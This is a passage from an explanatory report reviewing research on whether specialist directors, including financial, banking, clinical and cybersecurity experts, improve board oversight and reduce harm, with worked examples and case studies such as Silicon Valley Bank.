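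They say a specialist can help the board analyse an unfamiliar problem, anticipate trouble instead of reacting to it, and resist groupthink. But they also list five drawbacks. The supply of good candidates is small, so a company may settle for someone with little time or little understanding of the business. Colleagues may trust the specialist too much. Extra seats make boards larger and slower. A narrow pool of experts can make a board less diverse in other ways. A company may also use the appointment to relieve public pressure without changing its behaviour, a practice they call board washing.

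### When colleagues defer or stop looking

Shapira and Nili claim that a specialist can make the board worse at the specialist's own subject. They base this on research into group decisions, which finds that people rely too heavily on those they see as experts. For illustration, suppose a plan has a dangerous flaw, and each of nine generalist directors independently has a 10% chance of spotting it. The chance that at least one does is 61%. Now add a specialist with a 50% chance. If everyone keeps looking, the board's chance rises to 81%, but if the nine leave the matter to the specialist, it falls to 50%.

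The result depends heavily on the assumption that directors notice flaws independently. Nine generalists who have read the same slides will tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, they all notice a flaw or all miss it, so their combined chance of catching it is only 10%, and the specialist is a large improvement even if everyone else stops looking. Deference therefore does the most harm on boards whose members bring different knowledge and ask different questions, and very little on boards that rely entirely on management's presentation.

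Voting records are weak evidence on whether directors defer to a specialist colleague. In about two-thirds of the disputed Chinese proposals, only one independent director dissented, and nearly all the proposals passed, which seems to count against deference. But votes miss any objection that led management to change its plan, so the records mostly contain objections that failed to persuade. They are even less informative about the more dangerous kind of deference, in which the specialist sees no problem and nobody else asks questions. The board then approves the plan unanimously, and because it approves almost everything that way, the vote doesn't show whether anyone deferred.

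There is better evidence on whether directors leave work to one another. In the Israeli minutes, meetings with more directors present produced more requests for information, and with each additional director, a disagreement with the chief executive was about 20% more likely. Extra directors evidently did not make the board as a whole do less, although more of them may have attended because they expected a dispute. But these directors were not specialists, and a colleague who is officially the expert gives the others a better excuse to do less.

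China's regulators may have accidentally strengthened that excuse. Jiang and colleagues found signs that when one director had dissented, regulators were also more lenient with the other independent directors on that board. The effect was statistically weaker than for the dissenters themselves, but it means a colleague's dissent could give directors some protection. A court that accepted a safety expert's presence as proof of the whole board's diligence would likewise encourage the other directors to leave safety to the expert.

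### Specialists who keep to one subject

Directors themselves worry more about specialists who have little to contribute outside their field. The *Director Pulse Survey* (2024), by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, covered 502 directors, who together reported about 1,100 specialist appointments in three years. It drew more written comments than any of the firm's earlier surveys. Some respondents wrote that specialists steer the board towards their own subject, stay silent on others, or find that colleagues ignore them when they do speak. The harshest used the phrase "one-trick pony". The survey does not report how many held each view, and generalists may have some interest in arguing that boards need them.

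For safety, a specialist's silence on other subjects matters more than their enthusiasm for their own, because many decisions that affect safety reach the board as budgets, bonus schemes or deadlines. At a chemical plant, an early retirement plan like those in the Israeli minutes could remove the operators who best understand the equipment, but it would probably appear on the agenda as a personnel matter. A specialist who speaks only on items labelled "safety" would miss it, and one whom colleagues ignore on personnel matters might raise it without effect. A safety director therefore needs to know enough about the business to recognise when a decision affects safety, and needs enough standing to interrupt the discussion and raise the risk.

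### Appointments made for show

The cybersecurity figures are good evidence that companies exaggerate their boards' expertise, but much weaker evidence that they appoint real specialists only for appearances. A company can exaggerate in its skills matrix and still appoint a capable expert. Proving board washing would require evidence that companies behaved no better after appointing a specialist, and Shapira and Nili did not collect any.

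Shapira and Nili suggest that appointing an expert is more likely to matter when the board often needs that expertise. Boeing agreed to appoint a flight-safety expert when it settled a shareholder lawsuit over the 737 Max crashes, and its board has constant use for that knowledge. Their contrasting example is a climate expert at a software company that has little effect on the climate, whose board would seldom need the expert's knowledge. They also have more confidence in pressure aimed at one company's weakness than in demands that every company appoint the same kind of expert.

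The Spencer Stuart survey roughly fits this. Among directors whose boards had added a cybersecurity or technology specialist, 92% said oversight of that area had improved, as did 87% of those whose boards had added an AI specialist. For diversity and inclusion specialists, 34% reported no effect or a negative one. But directors were rating their own boards' appointments, which they had little reason to criticize. They were also rating oversight, which is only indirect evidence of whether decisions changed.

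### New hazards

The survey's respondents saw most value in specialists where a threat was new or especially serious for the industry. One wrote that specialised skills are "great for emerging challenges that are not yet well understood". Generalists can rely on regulations, insurers' requirements and decades of accident reports when they oversee an old hazard. Much of this is missing for a new one, and a board without a specialist may not know which tests to ask for. In a 2023 survey that Shapira and Nili cite, a third of directors said their board lacked the expertise to oversee cybersecurity, and more than 40% said the same of climate risks.

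Some of Spencer Stuart's respondents would rather fill gaps in the board's expertise with consultants, an advisory council, training for existing directors or the company's own experts. These are easier to replace as the hazard changes, and they do not occupy a board seat for years. But company experts report to the managers whose plans the board is judging, and a consultant normally answers the question the client asked. A director can ask a different question, demand a document and vote. The case for giving a specialist a seat is therefore strongest when the board has reason to doubt what management tells it, or when nobody yet knows which questions matter.

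Deference to the specialist is most dangerous when a hazard is new, because the other directors have few other ways to check what the specialist tells them. Almandoz and Tilcsik linked expert-heavy boards at American banks to a higher risk of failure when uncertainty was high, which suggests that this is a practical concern. A board can reduce the danger by having a second, independent expert review the most important judgements, and by asking the specialist what evidence would change their mind. Generalists can follow the answer even when they cannot judge the technical details.

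## Do financial and industry experts on boards make companies safer?

Most research on expert directors concerns finance. American rules have pushed listed companies to put financial experts on their boards since 2003, and bank regulators now require large banks to have a director with experience of managing risk. Misstated profits don't physically injure anyone, but like safety hazards such as corroding pipes, they can stay hidden for years, managers may prefer not to look for them, and a few part-time directors are expected to notice them. They are also easier to study, because companies must disclose corrections to their published accounts.

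### The audit committee and section 407

An audit committee oversees the company's accounts, the internal checks on them, and the outside auditor, but it has little time to do so. The typical committee studied in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2003) had three members and met two or three times a year.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Section 407 requires a company to disclose whether its audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if it has none, to explain why. The act doesn't require companies to appoint an expert, but Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, consider it a mandate in practice, presumably because few boards want to give investors that explanation. Regulators first proposed to count mainly people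 with accounting experience as experts, but they settled on a broader definition that also includes people who have supervised the preparation of accounts, as most chief executives have.

Companies responded quickly. Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005) reports that the share of S&P 500 boards identifying a financial expert rose from 21% in 2003 to 91% in 2004. Part of the increase probably came from companies naming people they already had, much as they later did with cybersecurity, because the New York Stock Exchange already required its companies to have someone with accounting or financial expertise on the audit committee.

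### Experts and corrected accounts

Agrawal and Chadha studied 159 American companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001, before section 407 existed. They left out restatements made for technical reasons, such as a change in accounting rules. They matched each company with one of similar size in the same industry that had not restated, and compared the two groups' boards. They counted independent directors as experts if they were qualified accountants or financial analysts, or had managed a company's finances.

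| | Restated | Did not restate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert on the board | 18% | 44% |
| Expert on the audit committee | 15% | 33% |
| Median share of independent directors on the board | 71% | 71% |
| Chief executive chairs the board | 64% | 62% |

Expertise apparently made a large difference to whether companies had to restate their earnings. Agrawal and Chadha report that, after adjusting for company size and past profitability, an expert on the board lowers the probability of a restatement by 0.31, and one on the audit committee lowers it by 0.23. Directors' independence, which reformers had mostly asked for, made no difference.

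The reductions of 31 and 23 percentage points apply to a pair of companies, one of which has restated. A company's ordinary risk of restating is much smaller than either figure. If the two companies are otherwise alike, each has a 50% chance of being the one that restated. If only one has an expert on its board, its chance drops to about 19%. Because restatements are rare, this means the company with the expert has roughly a quarter of the other's risk.

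That is a surprisingly large effect for someone who attends a few meetings a year. Agrawal and Chadha had recognized that the expert's colleagues might relax and the committee might get worse. If the colleagues did relax, other effects more than offset it.

These companies chose their own directors, so any difference between companies with experts and those without may be a selection effect. Agrawal and Chadha checked whether well-managed companies were more likely to appoint experts, and found almost no correlation between having an expert and profitability over the previous three years. This is a weak test, because a profitable company can have dishonest managers. It would be more useful to know whether the chief executive wanted anyone to examine the accounts closely.

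Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, analysed 21,039 annual observations of American companies from 2006 to 2017. They scored each chief executive's power using measures such as shareholdings, prestige and social ties to the directors who nominate new board members. An average company had a 13% chance of appointing an accounting expert to its audit committee. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of chief executive power cut that chance by 23%, to about 10%. The experts at companies with powerful chief executives also tended to have less experience, lower standing or closer social ties to the chief executive, and the more effective ones were less likely to chair the committee.

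Bedford and colleagues found that experts at companies with domineering chief executives did not leave more often or receive higher pay. One would expect both if experts avoided these companies because they saw the job as a risk to their reputation. Chief executives are not allowed to sit on the committee that nominates directors, so their influence has to be informal. Bedford and colleagues cite interviews in which 73% of directors said that chief executives influenced the choice of audit committee members.

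This makes Agrawal and Chadha's result harder to accept at face value. If a chief executive who wants little oversight of the accounts keeps experts off the board, problems in the accounts may be due to the chief executive rather than the lack of experts. The last row of the table is some evidence against this, but it would not capture a friendship between the chief executive and a member of the nominating committee.

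### What kind of expert, and on what kind of committee

Defond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, instead examined how share prices responded to 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees before Sarbanes-Oxley took effect. They compared each company's share price movement over the three days around the announcement with what would otherwise be expected. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert. They did not react when the new member was a financial expert without an accounting background, though the final rule counts these experts too. A smaller study of 136 appointments, *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, found that prices rose when financial experts were appointed.

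This design avoids part of the selection problem because it compares a company with itself a few days earlier. But investors can also learn other things from an announcement, such as that managers are confident enough in their accounts to invite an accountant onto the board. Share prices also reflect what investors expect an expert to do, which may differ from what the expert does.

The price rise was concentrated among companies whose governance was already fairly strong. Defond and colleagues suggest that experts need a board that will use their expertise. By contrast, *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management* (Carcello, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2006) found that experts reduced earnings manipulation at companies where other governance was weak. Both could be true, since an expert has more to correct at a badly governed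 company, but investors may still doubt that anyone there will listen. The evidence does not settle whether an expert can substitute for a good board or only add to one.

Badolato and colleagues partly answer this question by studying accounting irregularities, which they identified from fraud cases brought by the authorities and from settled shareholder lawsuits. About 2.8% of companies had one in a given year. They measured the status of audit committee members and managers by how many other boards each person sat on and whether they had attended an elite university. Companies whose audit committees had high status relative to management were 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points less likely to have an irregularity, and expertise on the committee deterred irregularities only at those companies.

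Badolato and colleagues then repeated the test on accounts that companies had corrected because of honest errors, and the combination of expertise and status made no difference. This suggests that the combination works mainly by deterring managers from cheating in front of people they respect. That makes the result less encouraging for safety, because many dangerous faults are honest mistakes that nobody is trying to hide. One audit committee chair, whom Badolato and colleagues quote from earlier interviews, thought that detecting fraud was "totally beyond the competency of any audit committee member".

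The push for expertise may also have weakened audit committees by lowering their status relative to management. Between 2001 and 2008, the average number of financial experts on these committees rose every year while the committees' relative status fell. Companies had to look beyond the usual candidates, and a retired auditor typically has less status than a retired chief executive. A company that needs a process-safety engineer on its board may face the same trade-off between expertise and status.

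### Why a bank's experts may favour risk

In banking, the outcome is closer to an industrial accident, because a bank that takes too much risk can collapse suddenly, and much of the loss falls on people who had no say in the decision. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, many critics blamed bank boards for not understanding what their banks were buying. At the start of the crisis, only two of the 12 independent directors of JPMorgan Chase, one of the largest American banks, had financial expertise by Minton, Taillard and Williamson's definition.

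Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others during the boom and much worse once it ended. This suggests that a lack of financial expertise on boards was not the main reason banks took so much risk.

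The 2010 draft of the study, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, covers between 193 and 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. About a quarter of them had no financial expert among their independent directors. Large banks with more of these experts held less capital to absorb losses, but had not lent more against property. Banks with a higher proportion of independent directors, whatever their background, had less volatile shares.

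Minton and colleagues had expected that experts might encourage risk, because the government can bear some of a bank's losses. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and owes $90 million to depositors, whose money the government insures. Safe loans will leave the bank with assets of $102 million. Risky loans will leave it with either $120 million or $70 million, with equal probability.

| Average result, $ million | Safe loans | Risky loans |
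|---|---|---|
| Value of the bank's assets | 102 | 95 |
| Shareholders' part | 12 | 15 |
| Paid by the deposit insurer | 0 | 10 |

The risky loans are a bad investment overall, but they are better for shareholders. If things go well, shareholders keep the $30 million left after depositors are paid. If things go badly, they lose only what they put in, and the insurer covers the rest of the loss. A director who understands this and thinks the job is only about shareholders' returns will vote for the risky loans, while one who doesn't understand it might vote for the safe ones out of caution.

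Minton and colleagues cannot prove that experts caused the risk. A bank willing to take risks may recruit financiers because it plans to do complicated things, and boards changed too little over the period for the researchers to compare each bank before and after an appointment. The link between experts and poor share performance during the crisis also disappeared in the full sample once they adjusted for property lending, funding and holdings of mortgage securities, though it remained among large banks. They acknowledge that banks inclined to take risks might have done even worse without experts. The results still cast doubt on the idea that knowledgeable directors automatically make a bank safer.

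*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found similar results in a very different kind of bank. Among 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany between 2004 and 2009, those with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and did not perform better. Cooperative banks belong to their members, many of them local customers, so pressure from stock-market investors is an unlikely explanation. Froneberg and colleagues suspect overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on these boards.

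### Too many bankers

Overconfidence is also central to the best-known study of industry experts, directors who have spent most of their careers in the company's own industry. *When experts become liabilities* (Almandoz and Tilcsik, 2016) followed 1,307 local American banks from 1996 to 2012 and recorded which directors were bankers by profession.

Almandoz and Tilcsik explain in LSE Business Review's *Experts on corporate boards* (2016) that, across all the banks, the proportion of bankers on the board had no clear relationship with survival. But among banks that faced unusual uncertainty because they were growing fast, lending in unfamiliar markets or competing hard for local business, those with more bankers on the board were more likely to fail.

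The explanations come from interviews with 73 chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants. Bankers carried over habits from earlier jobs and found it hard to see new situations afresh. They also trusted their own judgement of loans that the rest of the market rejected, and some believed that "almost every deal is doable". Directors from other professions wanted fuller explanations before agreeing, but were reluctant to challenge colleagues with long banking careers. IESE Business School's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016) adds that experts may hide gaps in their knowledge because others expect them to know the answer.

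These interviews make the statistical result more believable, but they don't show that the same things happened at the banks that failed. Rapid growth precedes many bank failures whoever sits on the board. Almandoz and Tilcsik therefore compare growing banks that had many bankers on their boards with growing banks that had few, and they adjust for some banks being more inclined than others to fill their boards with bankers. These steps don't rule out the possibility that a bank recruits bankers because it has already decided on an aggressive plan.

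The study is also more about the share of experts on a board than about whether the board has any. Most of the boards had at least two bankers among about ten directors, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of a board's first expert. Almandoz and Tilcsik recommend balancing bankers with people from other fields rather than removing them. The finding would be more of a concern for an AI company with five machine-learning researchers on a board of nine than for a mining company with one geologist.

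Directors from another industry can also bring the wrong habits to companies outside banking. Minton and colleagues cite Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008), who found that financial experts on the boards of non-financial companies could influence corporate decisions in ways that did not necessarily benefit shareholders. The experts clearly had influence, but such influence can make decisions worse.

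### The standing of the risk manager

Industry experience looks more useful when it comes with information and authority. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of how seriously the 74 largest listed American bank groups took risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, the executive who monitors risk across the company, and if that officer was among its five best-paid executives and earned a salary close to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the directors on its risk committee had worked in banking and met often.

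Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed, and fewer of their loans went bad. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over nine years, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between cautious and reckless banks. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was 0.62 standard deviations lower the following year. They measured tail risk as the average loss on a bank's shares on the stock market's worst 5% of days. They later extended the analysis to 1995 to 2010 and found that higher scores also went with higher returns on assets.

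Of the bank studies, this one deals best with the problem of selection, although a bank that becomes more cautious might both promote its risk officer and cut its risks. It is weaker evidence about expert directors because its index combines their banking experience with other measures, which mostly capture whether a full-time executive has the rank to stop a trader. The directors' experience may have helped only because someone was giving the committee reliable information. Gontarek and Belghitar (2018), in *Risk governance*, similarly found that boards' practices for setting how much risk the bank would accept were strongly associated with its performance and tail risk.

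American regulation now combines these elements. A rule of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in the Code of Federal Regulations requires banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets to have a separate risk committee. At least one member must have experience of "identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex financial firms". An independent director must chair the committee, which must meet at least quarterly and keep full records. The group must also have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and whose pay does not discourage an objective view of the risks. A parallel rule for larger groups, in the 2023 edition of the Code, requires the same expertise.

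Unlike Section 407, this rule does not let a company explain why it has no expert. It also gives the expert a source of information other than the chief executive, which, judging by the models of boards, is what an expert most needs.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, shows that a committee may achieve little if a bank does not put these arrangements into practice. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. It had taken large, mostly uninsured deposits that customers could withdraw at any time, and invested them in long-term securities. When interest rates rose, the securities lost value. Customers noticed and withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day.

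The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure blamed the board and management first, but also criticised the Federal Reserve's own supervisors. It found that management had not given the full board adequate information. From July 2022, the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, but management's updates to directors did not properly highlight the problem until November. The board put short-term profit ahead of managing risk, and one director told supervisors that controls always lag growth. Executives' pay depended on earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

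The board also lacked expertise. GARP (2023), an association of risk managers, quotes the Federal Reserve as saying that the directors "lacked large bank experience". According to NACD, an American association of company directors, the risk committee had no chair in 2022 and none of its members had direct experience of risk management. If so, the committee lacked two things that the federal rule is meant to guarantee.

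Directors didn't need expertise to spot some of the bank's warning signs. Since 2017 it had on and off breached limits on interest-rate risk that the board itself had set, and any director can see that a number is over a limit. But in April 2022 management dealt with a breach by changing its assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank, which lowered the measured risk without changing the real risk. A generalist would probably have seen only that the number was acceptable again, while someone who had managed a large bank's balance sheet would have had good reason to ask what had changed.

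It is less clear that the question would have changed anything. In May 2022, after reviewing the board's effectiveness and the bank's risk management, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (2022) told the directors that the bank's risk-management programme was not effective. The board had this expert opinion, from people with legal powers, more than nine months before the collapse. The Federal Reserve found that directors often treated such criticisms as a compliance exercise. Supervisors had said as early as 2020 that the risk function lacked the authority, tools and resources to do its job, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. An expert director would have depended on that function for information.

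A decade earlier, critics had made a similar complaint about JPMorgan after its heavy trading losses in London in 2012. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* describes a risk committee that included the president of a natural history museum, the head of a manufacturing company and an investor who had last worked on Wall Street in 1985. The bank added a retired chairman of the accounting firm KPMG that July. Articles rarely cover similar committees at banks that avoid trouble, so these two cases are weak evidence that inexperienced committees make banks less safe.

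### Knowledge and motive

A financial expert on an audit committee can spot false figures and usually has personal reasons to object to them. *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors* found that directors of companies that had overstated their earnings later lost about 25% of their seats on other boards, and that audit committee members lost more. The law also punishes false accounts, and most shareholders do not want them.

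Experts look helpful in accounting and much less so in banking, perhaps because bank shareholders can gain from a risk while others bear part of the losses. An expert who values a risky loan correctly may favour it because shareholders stand to gain. The federal rule addresses motive only for the chief risk officer, through requirements on pay. It requires the expert director to have experience but doesn't specify whose losses the director should consider.

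Hazardous industries resemble banking in this respect, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a chemical company worth $200 million could spend $5 million on a repair that would eliminate a 1% chance of an explosion causing $1 billion of damage, mostly to the neighbours. The expected damage is $10 million, so the repair is worth making. But the company can lose only $200 million, an expected loss of $2 million, so its shareholders are better off if it skips the repair.

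An engineer on the board who estimates the chance correctly and considers only shareholders will vote against the repair. A colleague with no technical training who guesses that the chance is 5% will calculate an average loss to the company of $10 million and vote for it. If the board follows the engineer, expertise will have made the plant more dangerous.

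## Do clinicians, engineers and security specialists on boards reduce harm?

In that example, the engineer's knowledge does harm because the company would not pay for most of the damage from an explosion. English public hospitals have no shareholders, so a doctor on the board does not have that reason to accept danger to patients, although the board may still be under pressure to save money. Hospitals also record every death. They are therefore a better place than banks to study whether expertise affects physical harm.

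### Doctors on English hospital boards

The National Health Service (NHS) runs its English hospitals through trusts, public bodies whose boards resemble those of companies. In *Clinicians on the board*, Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013) recorded the professional qualifications of trust directors from 2006/7 to 2008/9, for a total of 240 annual observations. On average, doctors held 14% of the seats, and nurses and other health professionals held 12%. The researchers compared these shares with a regulator's rating of each trust's quality, from 1 (weak) to 4 (excellent).

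Trusts with more doctors on the board had better ratings. An otherwise typical trust had a 23% chance of a top rating if doctors made up 8% of its board and a 30% chance if they made up 18%, which is roughly the difference between one doctor and two. The share of nurses was not reliably associated with ratings.

The ratings relied heavily on hospitals' self-assessments, which critics suspected were inflated. Veronesi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each trust's standardised mortality ratio, which compares its deaths with the number expected given its patients. A ratio of 100 means the two are equal. Trusts with more doctors on the board had lower ratios. The estimates imply that having one more doctor among twelve board members is associated with a ratio about 5 points lower, with a margin of error from about 1 to 9 points.

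At a trust that expects 1,000 deaths a year, 5 points would mean 50 fewer deaths, which is hard to attribute to one director. Having a doctor on the board is probably partly a sign that the trust is well run in other ways. *Does clinical management improve efficiency?*, by the same researchers, found that trusts with more doctors on their boards also had better ratings for managing money, although medical schools do not teach financial management.

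Veronesi and colleagues tested whether doctors on boards make hospitals better or good hospitals attract doctors to their boards. The result held when they used the previous year's board to predict the rating, but this only partly rules out the second explanation, because well-run trusts tend to stay well run. They also predicted the share of doctors on the board from the chief executive's background and the population the trust served, assuming that neither affects quality directly. That assumption is hard to accept for the chief executive's background, since the chief executive runs the hospital.

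Most of the clinicians were also executives, including the medical director and nurse director that the law requires. A medical director can change how surgeons work without a board decision. The findings therefore apply more to doctors in senior management than to physicians who join the board from outside. Even executives did not always persuade their boards. Veronesi and colleagues cite an earlier study of 22 NHS boards in which clinicians' effectiveness varied widely, especially where money dominated the discussion.

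Most other studies also find that hospitals with medical leaders provide better care. *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?*, a review of such studies, includes several with this result, but also one that found no difference in death rates or patients' experience.

The weak result for nurses may reflect the fact that the data come from before the Francis Inquiry into poor care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. Nurses held the same post then, but boards may have had less time for their expertise. After the inquiry, boards gave more of their agendas to quality. *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* describes strong nurse leadership at four of six trusts in this later period, and one chief nurse saw her role as "pricking the conscience of the board continuously".

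### What attentive hospital boards do

American research has focused on what boards do rather than who sits on them. *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010) surveyed the chairs of more than 700 hospital boards. Fewer than half rated quality as one of their top two priorities, and few had any training in it. O'Reilly (2009) reports that only 44% of the boards made quality one of their two main criteria for judging the chief executive. Hospitals whose leaders gave quality more weight scored better on standard measures of care.

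In a survey of 490 American hospitals, Jiang and colleagues (2009) identified some of the habits involved. Their two outcomes were how well hospitals followed recommended care, on 20 measures, and a mortality score adjusted for how ill the patients were, where lower is better. The table gives some of the results, as summarised in the systematic review *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*.

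| Board practice | Recommended care: with the practice | Without | Mortality score: with the practice | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a quality committee | 83.8% | 80.2% | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Has a specific item on quality in meetings | 83.2% | 78.5% | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Links executives' evaluations to quality and safety | 83.1% | 80.4% | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Receives reports of corrective action after harmful incidents | 82.5% | 81.8% | 7.0 | 6.6 |

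The differences are statistically significant in the first three rows but not in the last. One possible explanation is that directors can learn from a report of corrective action that staff have dealt with one incident, but need regular figures to see whether such incidents are becoming more common. Boards that used a dashboard comparing their hospital's figures with national benchmarks also had better results.

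These comparisons can't show which practice matters, because a board that sets up a quality committee will probably also discuss quality at its meetings and judge executives on it. It may also have hired a chief executive who already cared about quality.

### From the boardroom to the bedside

Hospital directors can affect patient care only through managers, because they don't treat patients themselves. In *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) used surveys of hospitals in the United States and England and found that hospitals with better-rated boards had better management, and that better-managed hospitals gave better care.

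The details suggest how a board's attention might affect patients. Managers monitored clinical quality better where boards paid more attention to it, and they were better at setting targets and running operations where boards made better use of clinical measures. Suppose a board asks for the rate of bloodstream infections every quarter. The chief executive expects the question and gives each ward a target. Ward managers start to check the figure every week, one of them finds and corrects a step that night staff are skipping when they change dressings, and fewer patients fall ill. But Tsai told Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals, that it doesn't work to measure doctors on infections while managers have incentives to pursue something else and the board follows a third set of figures.

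Hospitals whose boards scored in the top half scored 2.98 on management, against 2.70 for the rest. A board score one standard deviation higher went with a management score about 0.3 standard deviations higher. If that were a simple correlation, differences in board scores would account for about 9% of the variation in management scores, which is useful but leaves most of it unexplained.

As Healthcare Finance News points out, the analysis does not establish whether boards influence managers or the reverse. Competent managers produce clear figures on infections, which are easier for a board to discuss. The survey would then record an attentive board even if the managers had prompted that attention.

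### Why better oversight can mean more reported breaches

Research on board technology committees is complicated because a company may not know for months that someone has stolen its customers' data, whereas a hospital knows when a patient has died. Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, studied breaches that companies reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than those without one. Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, found the same for large and mid-sized American companies.

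The committees may have helped companies notice breaches. Suppose 100 companies without committees suffer a total of 10 breaches a year, notice half of them, and so report 5. If each company then forms a committee, and the committees cut total breaches to 8 but raise the share noticed to 90%, the companies would report about 7. Reported breaches would rise by more than 40% even though actual breaches fell by a fifth.

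*Identifying Data Breaches Timely* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2023) found in preliminary results that breached companies with a technology committee identified the breach sooner than those without one. Higgs and colleagues found that share prices fell less after an outside attack if the company had a technology committee, perhaps because investors expected these companies to respond better.

Another explanation is that companies set up committees because they have been attacked or expect to be. Frank's doctoral dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, analysed 70,606 annual observations of companies from 2004 to 2021, including 1,080 confirmed breaches. Most of the arrangements she examined, including technology committees and directors with technology or cybersecurity backgrounds, were associated with more breaches. Frank takes this as a sign that companies often add them after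 an incident.

Higgs and colleagues found that companies with young committees accounted for most of the extra breaches, and that companies became less likely to report a breach as their committees aged. Better detection alone can't explain this, since an experienced committee should be at least as good at finding breaches as a new one. Either established committees help prevent attacks, or the danger that led companies to create them has passed.

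Frank tried to separate these by comparing each company with itself over time. In that comparison, committees devoted to cybersecurity were associated with fewer breaches. But even this method can make a committee look more effective than it is. If a company creates a committee after a breach and then returns to its usual low risk, it will probably have fewer breaches after creating the committee than before, even if the committee had no effect. Only about 1.5% of the annual observations include a breach, so a few such companies could substantially affect the result.

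### Directors who understand security

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, an anonymous conference manuscript, covers 3,811 American companies between 2010 and 2021 and examines directors with a degree related to information technology. Companies with a higher share of these directors on their boards had fewer cases of phishing (messages that trick employees into revealing information), wrongly configured systems and unauthorised access. They did not have significantly fewer breaches overall, or fewer attacks with malicious software. The manuscript attributes this pattern to the directors making employees more careful, since phishing and configuration errors depend heavily on human mistakes. It found no sign that the directors raised spending on technology.

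These results rest on very few directors, since on average only 0.1% of board members had such a degree. If a typical board has ten members, that is one such director on about one board in a hundred, or some 220 of the 22,106 annual observations. Phishing attacks occurred in 0.3% of all observations, so the expected number among those 220 is below one even if the directors made no difference. Finding no attacks among them would not be surprising, although the result is highly significant in the statistical tests. The manuscript also reports that companies add technical directors after an attack and then suffer fewer breaches, which has the same weakness as the comparison of companies before and after they create a committee.

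*The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) used a broader idea of expertise in studying Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. Having a chief executive who had worked in information technology reduced the likelihood of a breach at larger companies compared with smaller ones, as did directors' ties to the boards of technology companies. Each had more effect when the other was present. Perhaps a knowledgeable director achieves more when the chief executive understands the advice.

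None of these studies can show what expert directors say that others do not. For *Inexpert Supervision* (2026), Lowry, Vance and Vance interviewed 20 directors, 11 cybersecurity executives and 7 consultants. Non-experts took the job seriously and did the same things as experts, such as receiving reports and questioning the chief information security officer, the executive in charge of protecting data. But their questions were often as vague as "How are we doing?" or came from something they had read in the news, and many relied on lists of recommended questions. A consultant quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (2025) said that real understanding shows in the follow-up questions, which no list can supply because they depend on the answer to the first.

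Some boards relied on the security chief to teach them how to supervise security, so the chief helped choose the standard for judging their own work. Most non-expert directors did not see self-serving reports from security chiefs as a problem. Lowry and colleagues then asked another 33 security chiefs what share of their peers slant what they tell directors to protect their own image or their bosses'. The median estimate was 40%, and only one person answered zero.

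This is the best evidence on how a security expert might change a board's work, but it doesn't show that experts reduce breaches. The experts and consultants who said that boards need more experts were also praising their own kind of knowledge. Directors without expertise have the opposite bias. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey*, 73% of about 160 directors said they understood cybersecurity well enough to oversee it effectively, and only 27% thought their board would benefit from recruiting an expert. If Lowry and colleagues are right, many of the 73% would be unable to tell if their understanding was too weak.

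### The disclosure rule that the regulator dropped

In March 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that listed companies disclose whether any director had cybersecurity expertise and, if so, what kind. The rule would not have required them to appoint anyone. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes New Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2022) explains that the proposal, unlike the rule on financial experts for audit committees, set no fixed criteria for expertise, though it suggested some things for companies to consider. A named expert would have had no greater legal liability than other directors.

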